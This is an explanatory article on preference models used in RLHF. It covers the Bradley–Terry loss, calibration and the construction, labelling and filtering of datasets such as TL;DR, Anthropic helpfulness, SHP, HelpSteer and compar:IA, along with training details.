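# Preference models trained on helpfulness and summarisation comparisons: data, training and evaluation

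## Preference models and the comparisons they learn from

A preference model is a language model that predicts which of two responses to the same prompt a person will judge better. It takes a prompt and one response as input and outputs a single number, the score. Developers train it on comparisons, each of which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response the labeller chose. The labeller is usually a contractor working to written instructions, but can be another language model. In summarisation, the prompt is a text and the responses are two summaries of it. For an assistant, the prompt is the conversation so far, the responses are two possible replies, and the labeller picks the more helpful one. Many papers call preference models "reward models".

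A preference model is an ordinary language model with a small addition. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and normally outputs a probability for each possible next token. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, added an output at the final token that gives a single number, which is higher for more desirable text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built the same kind of model for summaries of Reddit posts, starting from a model that could already write such summaries. The model scores the two responses in a comparison separately, so after training it can score a response on its own.

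Developers use the score in three ways. The best known is as a training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model, called the policy, generates responses, the preference model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score can also be used to filter responses without changing the policy. In this method, called best-of-N, the policy generates N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly used N = 16 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Finally, the score can stand in for human evaluators. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then trained policies to raise the score from one model and checked those policies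 with the other. If the two scores diverge, the policy has picked up quirks of one preference model that the other half of the data does not support.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it between training a model to imitate example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the answer. Preference models are used to score qualities that no program can check, such as tone, format and most of what makes a reply helpful.

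### Why people compare responses

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for every attempt, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a formula that computes it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The formula would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and a simple one would often give high scores to behaviour the person didn't want. People can still recognise a good attempt, so the researchers showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips from simulated robots and Atari games, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers. Training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to label, so the method is practical only because the fitted function supplies the remaining judgements.

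Summarisation did have a scoring formula, ROUGE, but researchers already knew that it tracked human judgement poorly. ROUGE counts how many of the short word sequences in a human-written reference summary reappear in the machine's summary. A good summary in different words therefore scores low, and a bad one can score well by reusing the right words in the wrong order. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes a news article in which one boxer, Pacquiao, promised to be on time after his opponent Mayweather had turned up late. The machine's summary attributed the promise to Mayweather, an error that barely affects a count of shared words.

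Böhm and colleagues also measured how well ROUGE matches human judgement, using crowdworkers' quality ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Within a set of summaries, ROUGE's ranking correlated with the human ratings at only 0.26 to 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect match. About 40% of the summaries that ROUGE rated as good were also good by the human ratings. ROUGE is better at ranking whole systems, because errors average out over many documents. Reinforcement learning doesn't benefit from this averaging because it uses the score of each individual summary.

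Labellers could instead give each response a mark out of ten. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. Comparisons also remove the effect of differences in strictness. A harsh labeller might give two summaries 3 and 5 and a generous one might give them 7 and 9, but both would prefer the same summary.

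A comparison label is still the labeller's opinion. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that labellers work under instructions and time pressure, that two reasonable people may disagree, and that a labeller may favour a long answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident answer that is wrong. A preference model learns any regularities in these choices, including unwanted ones.

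### The Bradley–Terry model and the loss

A single comparison shows which response won but not by how much. To get scores from many such results, most preference models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry set out in 1952. It assumes that every response has a score r, and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

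P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the predicted probability that A wins is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73, or 73%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, and a score difference of 1 equals about 174 Elo points by the conversion that Bai and colleagues give.

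Training also needs a measure of how wrong each prediction was. This is the loss:

loss = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. If A's score is higher than B's by 1, the model gives a probability of 0.73 to the labeller choosing A and 0.27 to the labeller choosing B. The loss is then 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B.

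| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring response | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Once a preference model scores the preferred response well above the other, widening the gap between their scores reduces the loss by almost nothing, but when the model confidently ranks the pair the wrong way round, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the gap.

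Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss, and a label the model gave a low probability changes the scores more than one it gave a high probability. At a gap of 1, the slope of the loss has a size of 0.27 for each label for A, which widens the gap, and 0.73 for each label for B, which narrows it. If 73% of labellers choose A and 27% choose B, these effects cancel and the gap stays at 1. The scores therefore reflect the strength of a preference, although no labeller reports it. Most pairs get only one label, so in practice the model has to estimate these shares from similar pairs.

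### What a score does and does not fix

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give a 73% probability that the first response is preferred, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary and a score of 3 alone does not mean that a response is good. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. The comparisons alone therefore do not show whether a response scoring 3 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 2 on another.

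Developers set the zero point of a preference model's scores by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to have mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the starting model. Unlike the zero point, the scale affects the model's predictions, since doubling every score would raise a predicted preference probability from 73% to 88%. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should test a preference model by its accuracy on new comparisons, its calibration and its effects in use, and not treat the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

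The Bradley–Terry formula is an approximation. It implies that labellers almost never choose the worse response when the gap between the two scores is large, but people make mistakes at a fairly steady rate. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

The formula also implies that gaps add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The larger of two versions of Meta's Llama 3 beat the smaller in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but the formula predicted 60.3% from their results against shared opponents. A plausible reason is that near-copies differ in few details, so the better one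 wins more reliably. Comparisons for preference models often pair two samples from one policy, which are also near-copies. In the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, such pairs were 1.17 times as decisive as the formula predicts, but this effect did not hold in the training portion alone. It is still unknown whether the assumption that gaps add up distorts preference models.

### Accuracy, agreement, calibration and KL divergence

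Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the preference model gives the labelled winner the higher score. The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two labellers, or a labeller and a model, choose the same response. With two responses and no ties, random guessing gets 50% on both measures. Disagreement among labellers limits how high accuracy can go. If people split 60 to 40 on every pair, even a model that always picks the majority's choice is right only 60% of the time.

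Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When two responses' scores differ by 1, people should prefer the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. A model can be well calibrated but have low accuracy if it predicts 60% on pairs where people split 60 to 40.

KL divergence measures how far a trained policy has moved from the model it started as. It is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gives a response and the probability the starting model gives it. A value of zero means no change. During reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the preference model's score to keep the policy's responses close to the kinds of text the preference model learned from.

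Accuracy, agreement and calibration all measure a preference model against the labellers' choices. A model can score well on all three and still favour the wrong responses if the labellers did. This problem arose in one of the earliest experiments with language models.

### Origins

The approach comes from learning to rank, which uses people's ratings or clicks to train search engines to order their results. In 2019 two groups applied it to summarisation.

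Böhm and colleagues turned their 2,500 rated summaries into pairs and trained a model with the Bradley–Terry loss. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.29 for the best version of ROUGE, and unlike ROUGE the model needed no reference summary. They then trained the same summariser once on ROUGE and once on the learned score. Readers rated the learned-score version higher on 75% of articles and the ROUGE version higher on 15%, although the ROUGE version had better ROUGE scores. The test covered only 20 articles and three readers, but it showed that changing the score used in training could noticeably change the summaries.

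Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, worked on a larger scale. They collected 60,000 labels, each the choice of the best of four summaries, and trained the language model GPT-2 against the resulting preference model. Labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news articles. These figures overstated how well the model summarised, because it mostly copied. It took 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles whole from the source. Labellers also preferred the summaries of a simple program that copied the first three sentences, choosing them over the trained model's by 55 to 45 on the posts and 60 to 40 on the news.

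The models that copied were accurate far more often than those that paraphrased. When the researchers checked 30 copied summaries from each source, 26 and 29 were accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, and did not mention copying. But accuracy does not explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers mainly checked whether sentences appeared in the original text, which is quick and would let them get through more work. On four-way choices between Reddit summaries, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labellers only 46% of the time. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) acknowledged that the system had matched the labellers' preferences, which were not always the researchers'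 own.

The preference model had learned what the labels contained, so changing the loss could not have fixed this. The next project changed the labelling instead. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes how the company hired about 80 contractors, trained them in its definition of a good summary, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often their choices matched the researchers'. The company also paid them by the hour so that nobody earned more by rushing.

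## How the comparison datasets were made

Collecting comparisons takes time and money, so many teams reuse data published by others. Shen, Sharma and Qin note in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that researchers often train preference models on a few public datasets. One team's decisions about prompts, labellers and filters can therefore affect many later models.

The best-known datasets differ on almost all of these decisions. The TL;DR comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues are named after "too long; didn't read", which Reddit users write before a short version of their own post. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had workers chat with an assistant and choose between its replies. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP, 2023) uses votes on Reddit comments as labels.

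NVIDIA has paid for a series of datasets. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues) had labellers rate individual responses, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) published direct comparisons of the same responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to more subjects and languages. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where the public votes on chatbots' answers.

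| Dataset | Comparisons | Prompts | Responses | Labellers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (2020) | 64,832 | Reddit posts | Summaries by models and by the posters | About 80 trained contractors, usually one per comparison | 9-point confidence scale |
| Anthropic helpfulness (2022) | About 118,000 | Labellers' own messages in a live chat | Replies from Anthropic's models | US crowdworkers, one per comparison | Choice with a strength |
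| SHP (2023) | 385,563 | Questions on 18 Reddit forums | Comments by Reddit users | Reddit voters | Net votes |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | 7,118, or 9,125 with ties | Mostly shared ChatGPT conversations | Mostly NVIDIA's models | About 1,000 people in the US, three to five per comparison | −3 to 3, with reasons |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 | Real users' conversations with chatbots | 17 models | Over 6,400 people in 77 countries or regions, three to five per comparison | −3 to 3, with reasons |
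| compar:IA (2026) | Over 250,000 votes | Visitors' own messages | Over 100 models | Anonymous volunteers | Preferred response |

### Prompts

The prompts determine which kinds of request a preference model can learn about. Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million Reddit posts. They removed duplicates, posts longer than 512 tokens, posts from forums that a general reader would struggle to follow, and posts on topics such as suicide. They then kept only those whose writers had summarised them in 24 to 48 tokens, which left 123,169 posts.

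The limit of 24 to 48 tokens was meant to reduce the effect of length. A longer summary can cover more of the post, so a labeller may prefer it even if it is no better written. Some of the effect remains, because a 48-token summary is still twice as long as a 24-token one, and the trained models learned to write near the top of the range. The posts are also a narrow sample, since about two thirds are about relationships.

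The researchers avoided news articles, a common test for summarisation, because copying an article's first three sentences works too well there. Their labellers preferred the copied sentences to the reference summaries, which were highlights taken from the news sites. The researchers examined 20 cases in which labellers had strongly preferred the copy. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, often because the writer had assumed readers would see the headline, and in 10 they included information that was not in the article. Labellers in an earlier study by Ziegler and colleagues had also preferred copied news sentences to human-written summaries, perhaps partly because of faults in those summaries.

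Bai and colleagues let the labellers write their own prompts, which could ask the assistant for help with any task involving text. The researchers suggested some tasks, such as pasting in a Wikipedia page and asking questions about it, or asking for a very short answer and rewarding the assistant for giving one. Because the labellers wrote the requests, they knew what they wanted from a reply, whereas someone reading the conversation later would have to guess. But every conversation is different, so it is hard to check one labeller's choices against another's.

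Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA took more than 95% of the prompts in HelpSteer2 from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. They sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across them so that common requests would not crowd out rare ones, and they gave the most complex prompts double weight. They removed programming questions and non-English prompts because their labellers lacked the expertise to judge them.

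The NVIDIA team had specialist labellers, so HelpSteer3-Preference could include 8,857 comparisons on code, covering 14 programming languages, and 8,063 in 13 languages other than English. Another 4,918 are on science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and the remaining 18,638 are general.

Wang and colleagues had labellers skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, unsafe requests, and questions that needed knowledge of events after July 2024. SHP does include legal and medical questions, with more than 30,000 comparisons from Reddit's forums for them, but anyone on Reddit can vote on the answers there.

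### The two responses

A preference model learns from the differences between the two responses in each comparison, so the source of those responses matters. In the TL;DR data, about 28,000 comparisons (44%) pair the poster's own summary with a model's. About 27,000 more pair two samples from the same model. These pairs are harder to judge, but they match how a preference model is used, which is to rank several responses from one policy.

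Stiennon and colleagues had no fixed plan for this mix. They trained a first preference model on about 10,800 labels and used it to produce better summaries, through best-of-N and reinforcement learning. They then sent samples of these summaries to the labellers and retrained the preference model on all the labels collected so far. Repeating the cycle matters because a policy's summaries change as it trains, and a preference model trained only on early summaries has no labels for the later ones.

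Bai and colleagues collected their helpfulness data in three batches for the same reason:

- The first batch has 44,000 comparisons of replies from an early assistant. This was a language model with 52 billion parameters, trained to behave as if its prompt contained examples of good conversations.
- The second has 52,000 comparisons of replies selected by best-of-N. The preference model that did the selecting had learned from the first batch.
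- The third has 22,000 comparisons of replies from models trained with RLHF, which the researchers updated roughly every week for about five weeks.

Later batches contain better replies on average, so they add examples of high-quality replies, of which a preference model would otherwise have few. In the third batch, some workers could also edit a reply, and the researchers recorded the edited version as better than the original. These edits produced fewer than 10% of the comparisons in that batch.

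Each chat continued from the reply the labeller chose, so conversations tended to improve as they went on. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. For a separate harmlessness dataset, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two, so those conversations tended to get worse.

For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA always paired responses from two different sources. Most responses came from its own models, and people wrote 5.9%. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA used 17 models of very different sizes, including a Google Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and its own Nemotron 4 with 340 billion.

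To keep ChatGPT's text out of the data, the team also replaced the assistant's earlier replies in longer conversations with new ones from its chosen models. The user's messages stayed the same, so a user can seem to be answering something the assistant never wrote. The team read about 100 of these conversations and found that such mismatches were rare.

### Instructions

Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. They listed six qualities in their instructions, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, conciseness and matching its style. They gave no formula for combining these, and told labellers they would learn the trade-offs through practice and feedback.

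Before reading the post, labellers also had to write down what they thought each summary meant. Someone who has just read the post can fill in whatever an unclear summary leaves out, so this step revealed ambiguities that labellers would otherwise have missed.

Labellers could still find it difficult to weigh accuracy against coverage. In one post, a woman planning her wedding worries that shopping for a dress without her mother will make her cry and offend her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentions the dresses and the bridal party, but wrongly says that she has doubts about trying dresses on. The other is accurate but mentions only the fear of crying and giving offence. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers picked this example because it was hard, and both choices are defensible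 under their instructions.

Bai and colleagues mostly let workers use their own idea of "helpful", hoping that variety and the number of people involved would make up for lighter checking. In the longer instructions, though, they described the help a friend or an expert would give, warned about invented facts and websites, and asked workers to check specific claims. In one of their examples of a bad reply, the assistant passes on advice about cats and dogs from its son Cody. The researchers did not expect much fact-checking in practice, and workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

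Researchers can check a label against a written criterion. For example, they can call it a mistake when a TL;DR labeller prefers a summary that misses the point of the post. They have much less basis for calling an Anthropic worker wrong for preferring a warm reply to a businesslike one, so a score learned from the Anthropic data is best understood as a prediction of what those workers liked.

NVIDIA's guidelines are more detailed than either. Labellers were to prioritise overall helpfulness, then correctness and completeness, then clarity, and to weigh errors by their effect rather than their number. In the guidelines' example, which asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, an answer with the right team but the wrong date and city should beat one that gets only the team wrong.

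Labellers were normally not to consider length directly, but if they considered two responses tied, they were to slightly prefer the shorter one. For code, they also checked whether the response had enough explanatory comments. For other languages, they penalised replies in the wrong language.

### Labellers

Stiennon and colleagues trained their contract labellers on a shared set of examples. For some examples, labellers immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labellers and dismiss the weakest.

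The researchers also checked whether labellers' standards drifted over the project. Most batches included comparisons between an early model's summaries and the posters' own, and the rate at which labellers preferred one to the other stayed roughly constant.

People who often disagreed with the researchers did not stay on the project, so the TL;DR labels are a good guide to what the researchers meant by quality but weaker evidence of what readers in general prefer.

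Bai and colleagues selected workers by their writing, guessing that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the assistant would also judge its replies well. Early on, about 20 prolific workers produced roughly 80% of the data, and the researchers kept those whose conversations were the most sophisticated and varied.

The researchers did not select workers for agreement with their own choices, partly because workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. In a later check, researchers and workers chose the same reply only about 63% of the time. A preference model trained on this data learns largely from the preferences of a few dozen people.

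NVIDIA hired labellers through outside companies on a much larger scale, with about 1,000 US labellers for HelpSteer2 and more than 6,400 labellers for HelpSteer3-Preference. For HelpSteer3-Preference, science labellers needed a relevant degree, code labellers needed work experience in software engineering, and multilingual labellers had to be fluent in the relevant language. Labellers could use a search engine to check facts but not AI tools.

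The mix of countries in these groups varied widely by subject. The United States accounted for 57% of the general labellers but only 25% of those judging code, while 35% of the code group came from India and Egypt.

Datasets also differ in the number of labels per comparison. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one so that they could cover more comparisons, while NVIDIA asked for three to five. With only one label, nobody can tell whether a surprising choice came from a careless labeller or from a close call. Several labels help to separate these cases but take several times as much work.

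### Answer scales and written reasons

Labellers for the TL;DR dataset used a 9-point scale to show how confident they were that one summary was better. NVIDIA's scale measures how much better one response is, from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). The two measures differ because a labeller can be certain that one response is only slightly better.

NVIDIA's scale has no zero, so labellers had to express at least a slight preference unless both responses were so poor that choosing a winner was pointless. Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage neutral ratings and make labellers look closely at small differences.

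Labellers for HelpSteer2 compared pairs of responses and also rated the helpfulness of each response on a five-point scale. The comparisons picked up differences that the scale was too coarse to record. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, labellers still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

The strength of a preference is harder to compare between groups of labellers, because the same score may not mean the same thing in each group. In the general, science and code parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, judgements cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while in the multilingual part they cluster around no difference. A different company supplied the multilingual labellers, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the company behind the other three groups may have trained its people to give stronger judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual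 prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less in quality.

NVIDIA's labellers also explained each preference in a sentence or two. In HelpSteer3-Preference, about half of these explanations contain words related to correctness. Researchers can use the explanations to study whether a model picks the right response for the right reason, which they can't do with labels alone. *RightDiff*, from November 2026, uses HelpSteer3 both for training and to check models' reasoning against people's. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains on 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 come from HelpSteer3 and have human-written reasons.

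### What the builders discarded

Stiennon and colleagues kept almost all of their labels for training, because the filtering they tried generally made the preference model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them still helped. Leaving out the labellers with poorer agreement did not help. The researchers used only the more confident labels to choose between trained preference models.

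Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison where the worker chose the weakest level of preference, and weighted the rest equally. They had told workers to choose a button near the middle when two replies were equally good or both had serious problems, so this filter removed many near-ties and some comparisons between two bad replies.

NVIDIA filtered the most heavily. For each comparison, the team kept the three labels closest together. If those three spanned more than 2 points, it discarded the comparison. Otherwise it averaged them and rounded the result to the nearest whole number.

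If four labellers answer −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three answers are −1, 2 and 3. These span 4 points, so the team discards the comparison. If three labellers answer −1, −1 and 1, the average is −0.33, which rounds to 0. The comparison then counts as a tie and the team does not train on it, even though two of the three labellers slightly preferred response 1.

HelpSteer2-Preference excluded the 10% of comparisons on which annotators' preferences varied too widely and the 22% that were ties, leaving 7,118 for training and validation. For the HelpSteer2 ratings, the team and its contractor excluded about half of the individual annotations collected.

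This kind of filtering produces cleaner labels, but it removes many of the pairs on which people disagreed, so a preference model has fewer chances to learn where opinion is divided. Agreement figures for the filtered data are also higher partly because those pairs are gone.

NVIDIA's approach seems to conflict with the finding that filtering made the TL;DR preference model less accurate. The number of labels per comparison may explain part of the difference. Removing a doubtful label discards the whole comparison if it is the only label, but if there are several, the team can often remove an outlier and keep the rest.

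### Votes as labels

Using votes that people have already cast is much cheaper than hiring labellers. SHP consists of pairs of Reddit comments that answer the same question, taken from 18 forums on subjects from baking to philosophy. The comment with the higher score (votes for it minus votes against it, plus one) counts as the more helpful. People wrote both comments in each pair, unlike in most of the other datasets.

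The main problem is that an early comment gets more readers, and so more chances to collect votes, so it can outscore a better comment that arrived later. The Stanford team therefore kept a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was not the earlier of the two. For example, if one comment has 20 points and another, posted three hours later, has 50, the team keeps the pair because the later comment scored higher despite having less time. If the earlier comment has the 50 points, the team leaves the pair out because that lead may come only from the head start.

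Each post needed a score of at least 10, and each comment a score of at least 2. The team excluded comments by moderators or by the person who asked the question, and took no more than 50 comments from any post. Even 50 comments can form 1,225 pairs, so without a cap a few very popular posts could have dominated the data.

The timing rule does not correct for the influence of earlier voters. Reddit shows a comment's score, and a high score attracts more votes, so an early lead can grow for reasons that have little to do with the comment. The total then differs from what the same people would have given without seeing the score.

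Some vote-based labels are also weaker evidence of preference than others. A comment that beats another by 3 points to 2 gets the same label as one that wins by 400 to 20. The dataset includes the ratio of the two scores, and its creators suggest that developers consider training only on the clearer wins.

The voters had no instructions, so they may have rewarded a comment for being funny or for agreeing with them. The Stanford team warns that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. The team chose forums where people value helpful answers, but it could not control individual votes.

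Newer datasets still derive their labels from vote counts. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* adds comments from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and contains between 1 and 10 million comparisons. LitBench, one of the test sets listed in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), also uses labels based on votes.

### Datasets released in 2026

The largest new release by number of labels is *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026). It presents 1.3 million human judgements comparing pairs of long answers to questions, and nine criteria for judging the quality of an answer.

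Other new data comes from "arenas", websites where people see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Voters see both responses together and do not see other people's votes before casting their own, so arenas avoid the head starts and visible scores that complicate Reddit votes.

Visitors to the website compar:IA type any message they like, read two answers side by side and can continue the conversation before voting. They learn which models they were talking to only after voting. They don't need an account and are not paid. By 7 February 2026, the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. About 89% of the prompts were in French, a language in which preference data had been scarce until then.

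The voters are not representative of the French public. Schools and universities use the site widely, which may be why science and education together make up about 32% of prompts. Like Reddit voters, visitors decide for themselves what makes an answer better.

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) starts from a later release with about 208,000 human reactions and removes ties and conversations in other languages, leaving 137,293 comparisons. In 19% of these, users had picked the two models themselves, which could make it easier to guess which was which.

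*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces 6,858 comparisons of websites that AI models had built at a user's request. To filter out careless votes, the researchers kept a vote only if the user had spent between one and ten minutes trying out the websites. They also removed ties and pairs of websites with almost identical code.

Privacy and licensing also limit what developers can do with public votes. Termignon and colleagues use a language model to check compar:IA conversations for personal information, and leave out the roughly 5% in which it finds some. The site's data has an open licence, but responses from proprietary models and some open ones are available only for analysis and evaluation, not for training models.

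## How a preference model is trained

Later projects have mostly kept the general training method that Stiennon and colleagues used for Reddit summaries, but have changed the starting model, the loss or the amount of data.

### The standard recipe

Stiennon and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model to write summaries, using examples written by Reddit users. The preference model started as a copy of this summariser. It could already understand a post and recognise the usual form of a summary, so it only had to learn from the comparisons which summaries people prefer.

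The researchers then replaced the output layer. After each token, a language model computes a list of numbers that represents the text so far (4,096 numbers in their model with 6.7 billion parameters). The original layer turns this list into next-token probabilities. The new layer computes the score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. Its weights start out random, while the rest of the model keeps its weights from summarisation training.

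The model scores both summaries in each comparison. After every batch of 64 comparisons, the training algorithm adjusts the model slightly to reduce the average loss.

The size of these adjustments, called the learning rate, shrinks as training goes on. Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven starting values. They also trained with 3 to 10 random seeds, because the seed set the new layer's initial weights and the order of the comparisons, and both affected the result. They kept the version that did best on a separate set of comparisons.

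The summarisation preference model was trained for one epoch (one pass through the data), probably to avoid overfitting. A model with billions of parameters can memorise the labels of some 65,000 comparisons, including the mistakes, without getting better at judging new summaries. Repeated passes can also make it overconfident, because widening the score gap on a correctly ranked pair still lowers the loss a little.

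Other teams have used more epochs. Askell and colleagues trained for one epoch on the summary comparisons but four on several sets of ethics questions, because the extra epochs improved performance on those questions. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues trained for eight epochs on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 data.

The last step is to shift the scores so that the human-written reference summaries have an average score of zero. A positive score then means the model rates a summary above the average reference summary.

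### Details that change the result

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the TL;DR project with openly available models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size with four random seeds and listed more than 20 details that a developer has to get right.

The new layer produces a number at every token, but the score is the number at a special token that marks the end of the summary. The loss uses only that number, so the numbers at earlier tokens have no meaning. In Huang and colleagues' models, the earlier numbers were almost always negative, even when the final score was positive.

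Askell and colleagues also found that adding an end marker made preference models more accurate, and suggested two reasons. A final word or two can reverse a statement's meaning, and the marker signals that no more text is coming. Without it, the model also has to produce a sensible score at every point where the text might stop.

Texts in a batch must have the same length, so programs fill up the shorter ones with padding tokens. Many developers use the end marker as the padding token, but training ignores padding, so a summariser trained this way never learns to produce the end marker and often keeps writing. Huang and colleagues therefore used a separate padding token. Their program also takes the score from the token just before the first padding token. If the end marker doubled as padding, the program would take the score from the last word of the summary instead of from the end marker.

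A summary without an end marker has no valid score, so Huang and colleagues gave such summaries a fixed score of −1 during reinforcement learning. This also discouraged the policy from writing needlessly long summaries.

A fixed penalty like this is one reason the zero point matters. The four 2.8-billion-parameter models differed only in their random seed, yet their average scores had a standard deviation of 2.4, larger than the standard deviation of about 1.4 for scores within a model. Without the shift, −1 could be a harsh penalty under one model and a good score under another.

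### Pre-training on forum votes

To reduce the number of human comparisons needed, Askell and colleagues added a stage between ordinary language-model training and training on those comparisons, and called it preference model pre-training. It uses judgements that people had already made online for other purposes:

- 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, ranked by votes and by whether the person asking had accepted the answer.
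- 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comment threads that differ only in the last comment, ranked by votes.
- 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after an editor undid suspected vandalism, with the restored version ranked higher.

The researchers then trained the models on small sets of comparisons and averaged the results over seven tests, including the TL;DR summaries. With 500 comparisons, pre-training clearly improved accuracy for models above about 1 billion parameters and did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, pre-training still helped the large models, but less. Forum votes can therefore replace some human labels, and they help most when a team has few labels.

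The forum data rarely resembled the final task, so Askell and colleagues got better results when they turned each ranking into two yes-or-no questions. If answer A had more votes than answer B, the model learned to score A higher with the word "good" in front of it than with "bad", and to score B higher with "bad" than with "good". This raised later accuracy by about 5 points with 500 comparisons and 2 points with 5,000, compared with training on the rankings directly.

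The researchers think rankings teach the model a detailed order, which it may have to unlearn when the next task orders things differently. They tested this by putting 676 made-up symbols in an arbitrary order, then training models first on a scrambled version of that order and then on the correct one. The more scrambled the first version was, the more examples the models needed later, and after heavy scrambling they did worse than models with no pre-training. Pre-training only on whether a symbol belonged to the top or bottom half helped about as much as pre-training on a moderately scrambled order.

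Pre-training also worked better when the model was still trained to predict the words of the preferred text. With the preference loss alone, pre-training helped when there were few human comparisons but hurt performance when there were more. Word prediction alone made little difference. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained only to rank forum posts picks up trivial cues such as length or common words, and that predicting the text forces it to use the content as well.

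### Ratings or comparisons

The Bradley–Terry loss requires comparisons, but a preference model can also be trained on ratings, using regression. Labellers rate each response on its own, and training reduces the squared difference between the model's score and the rating.

Datasets usually contain only one kind of label, so it is hard to tell which kind works better. HelpSteer2 has both kinds for the same prompts and responses. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used it to train a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters in several ways, then tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning.

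| Training method | RewardBench score, starting from Llama | Starting from the helpfulness-rating model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Regression on ratings of five qualities | 92.4 | – |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
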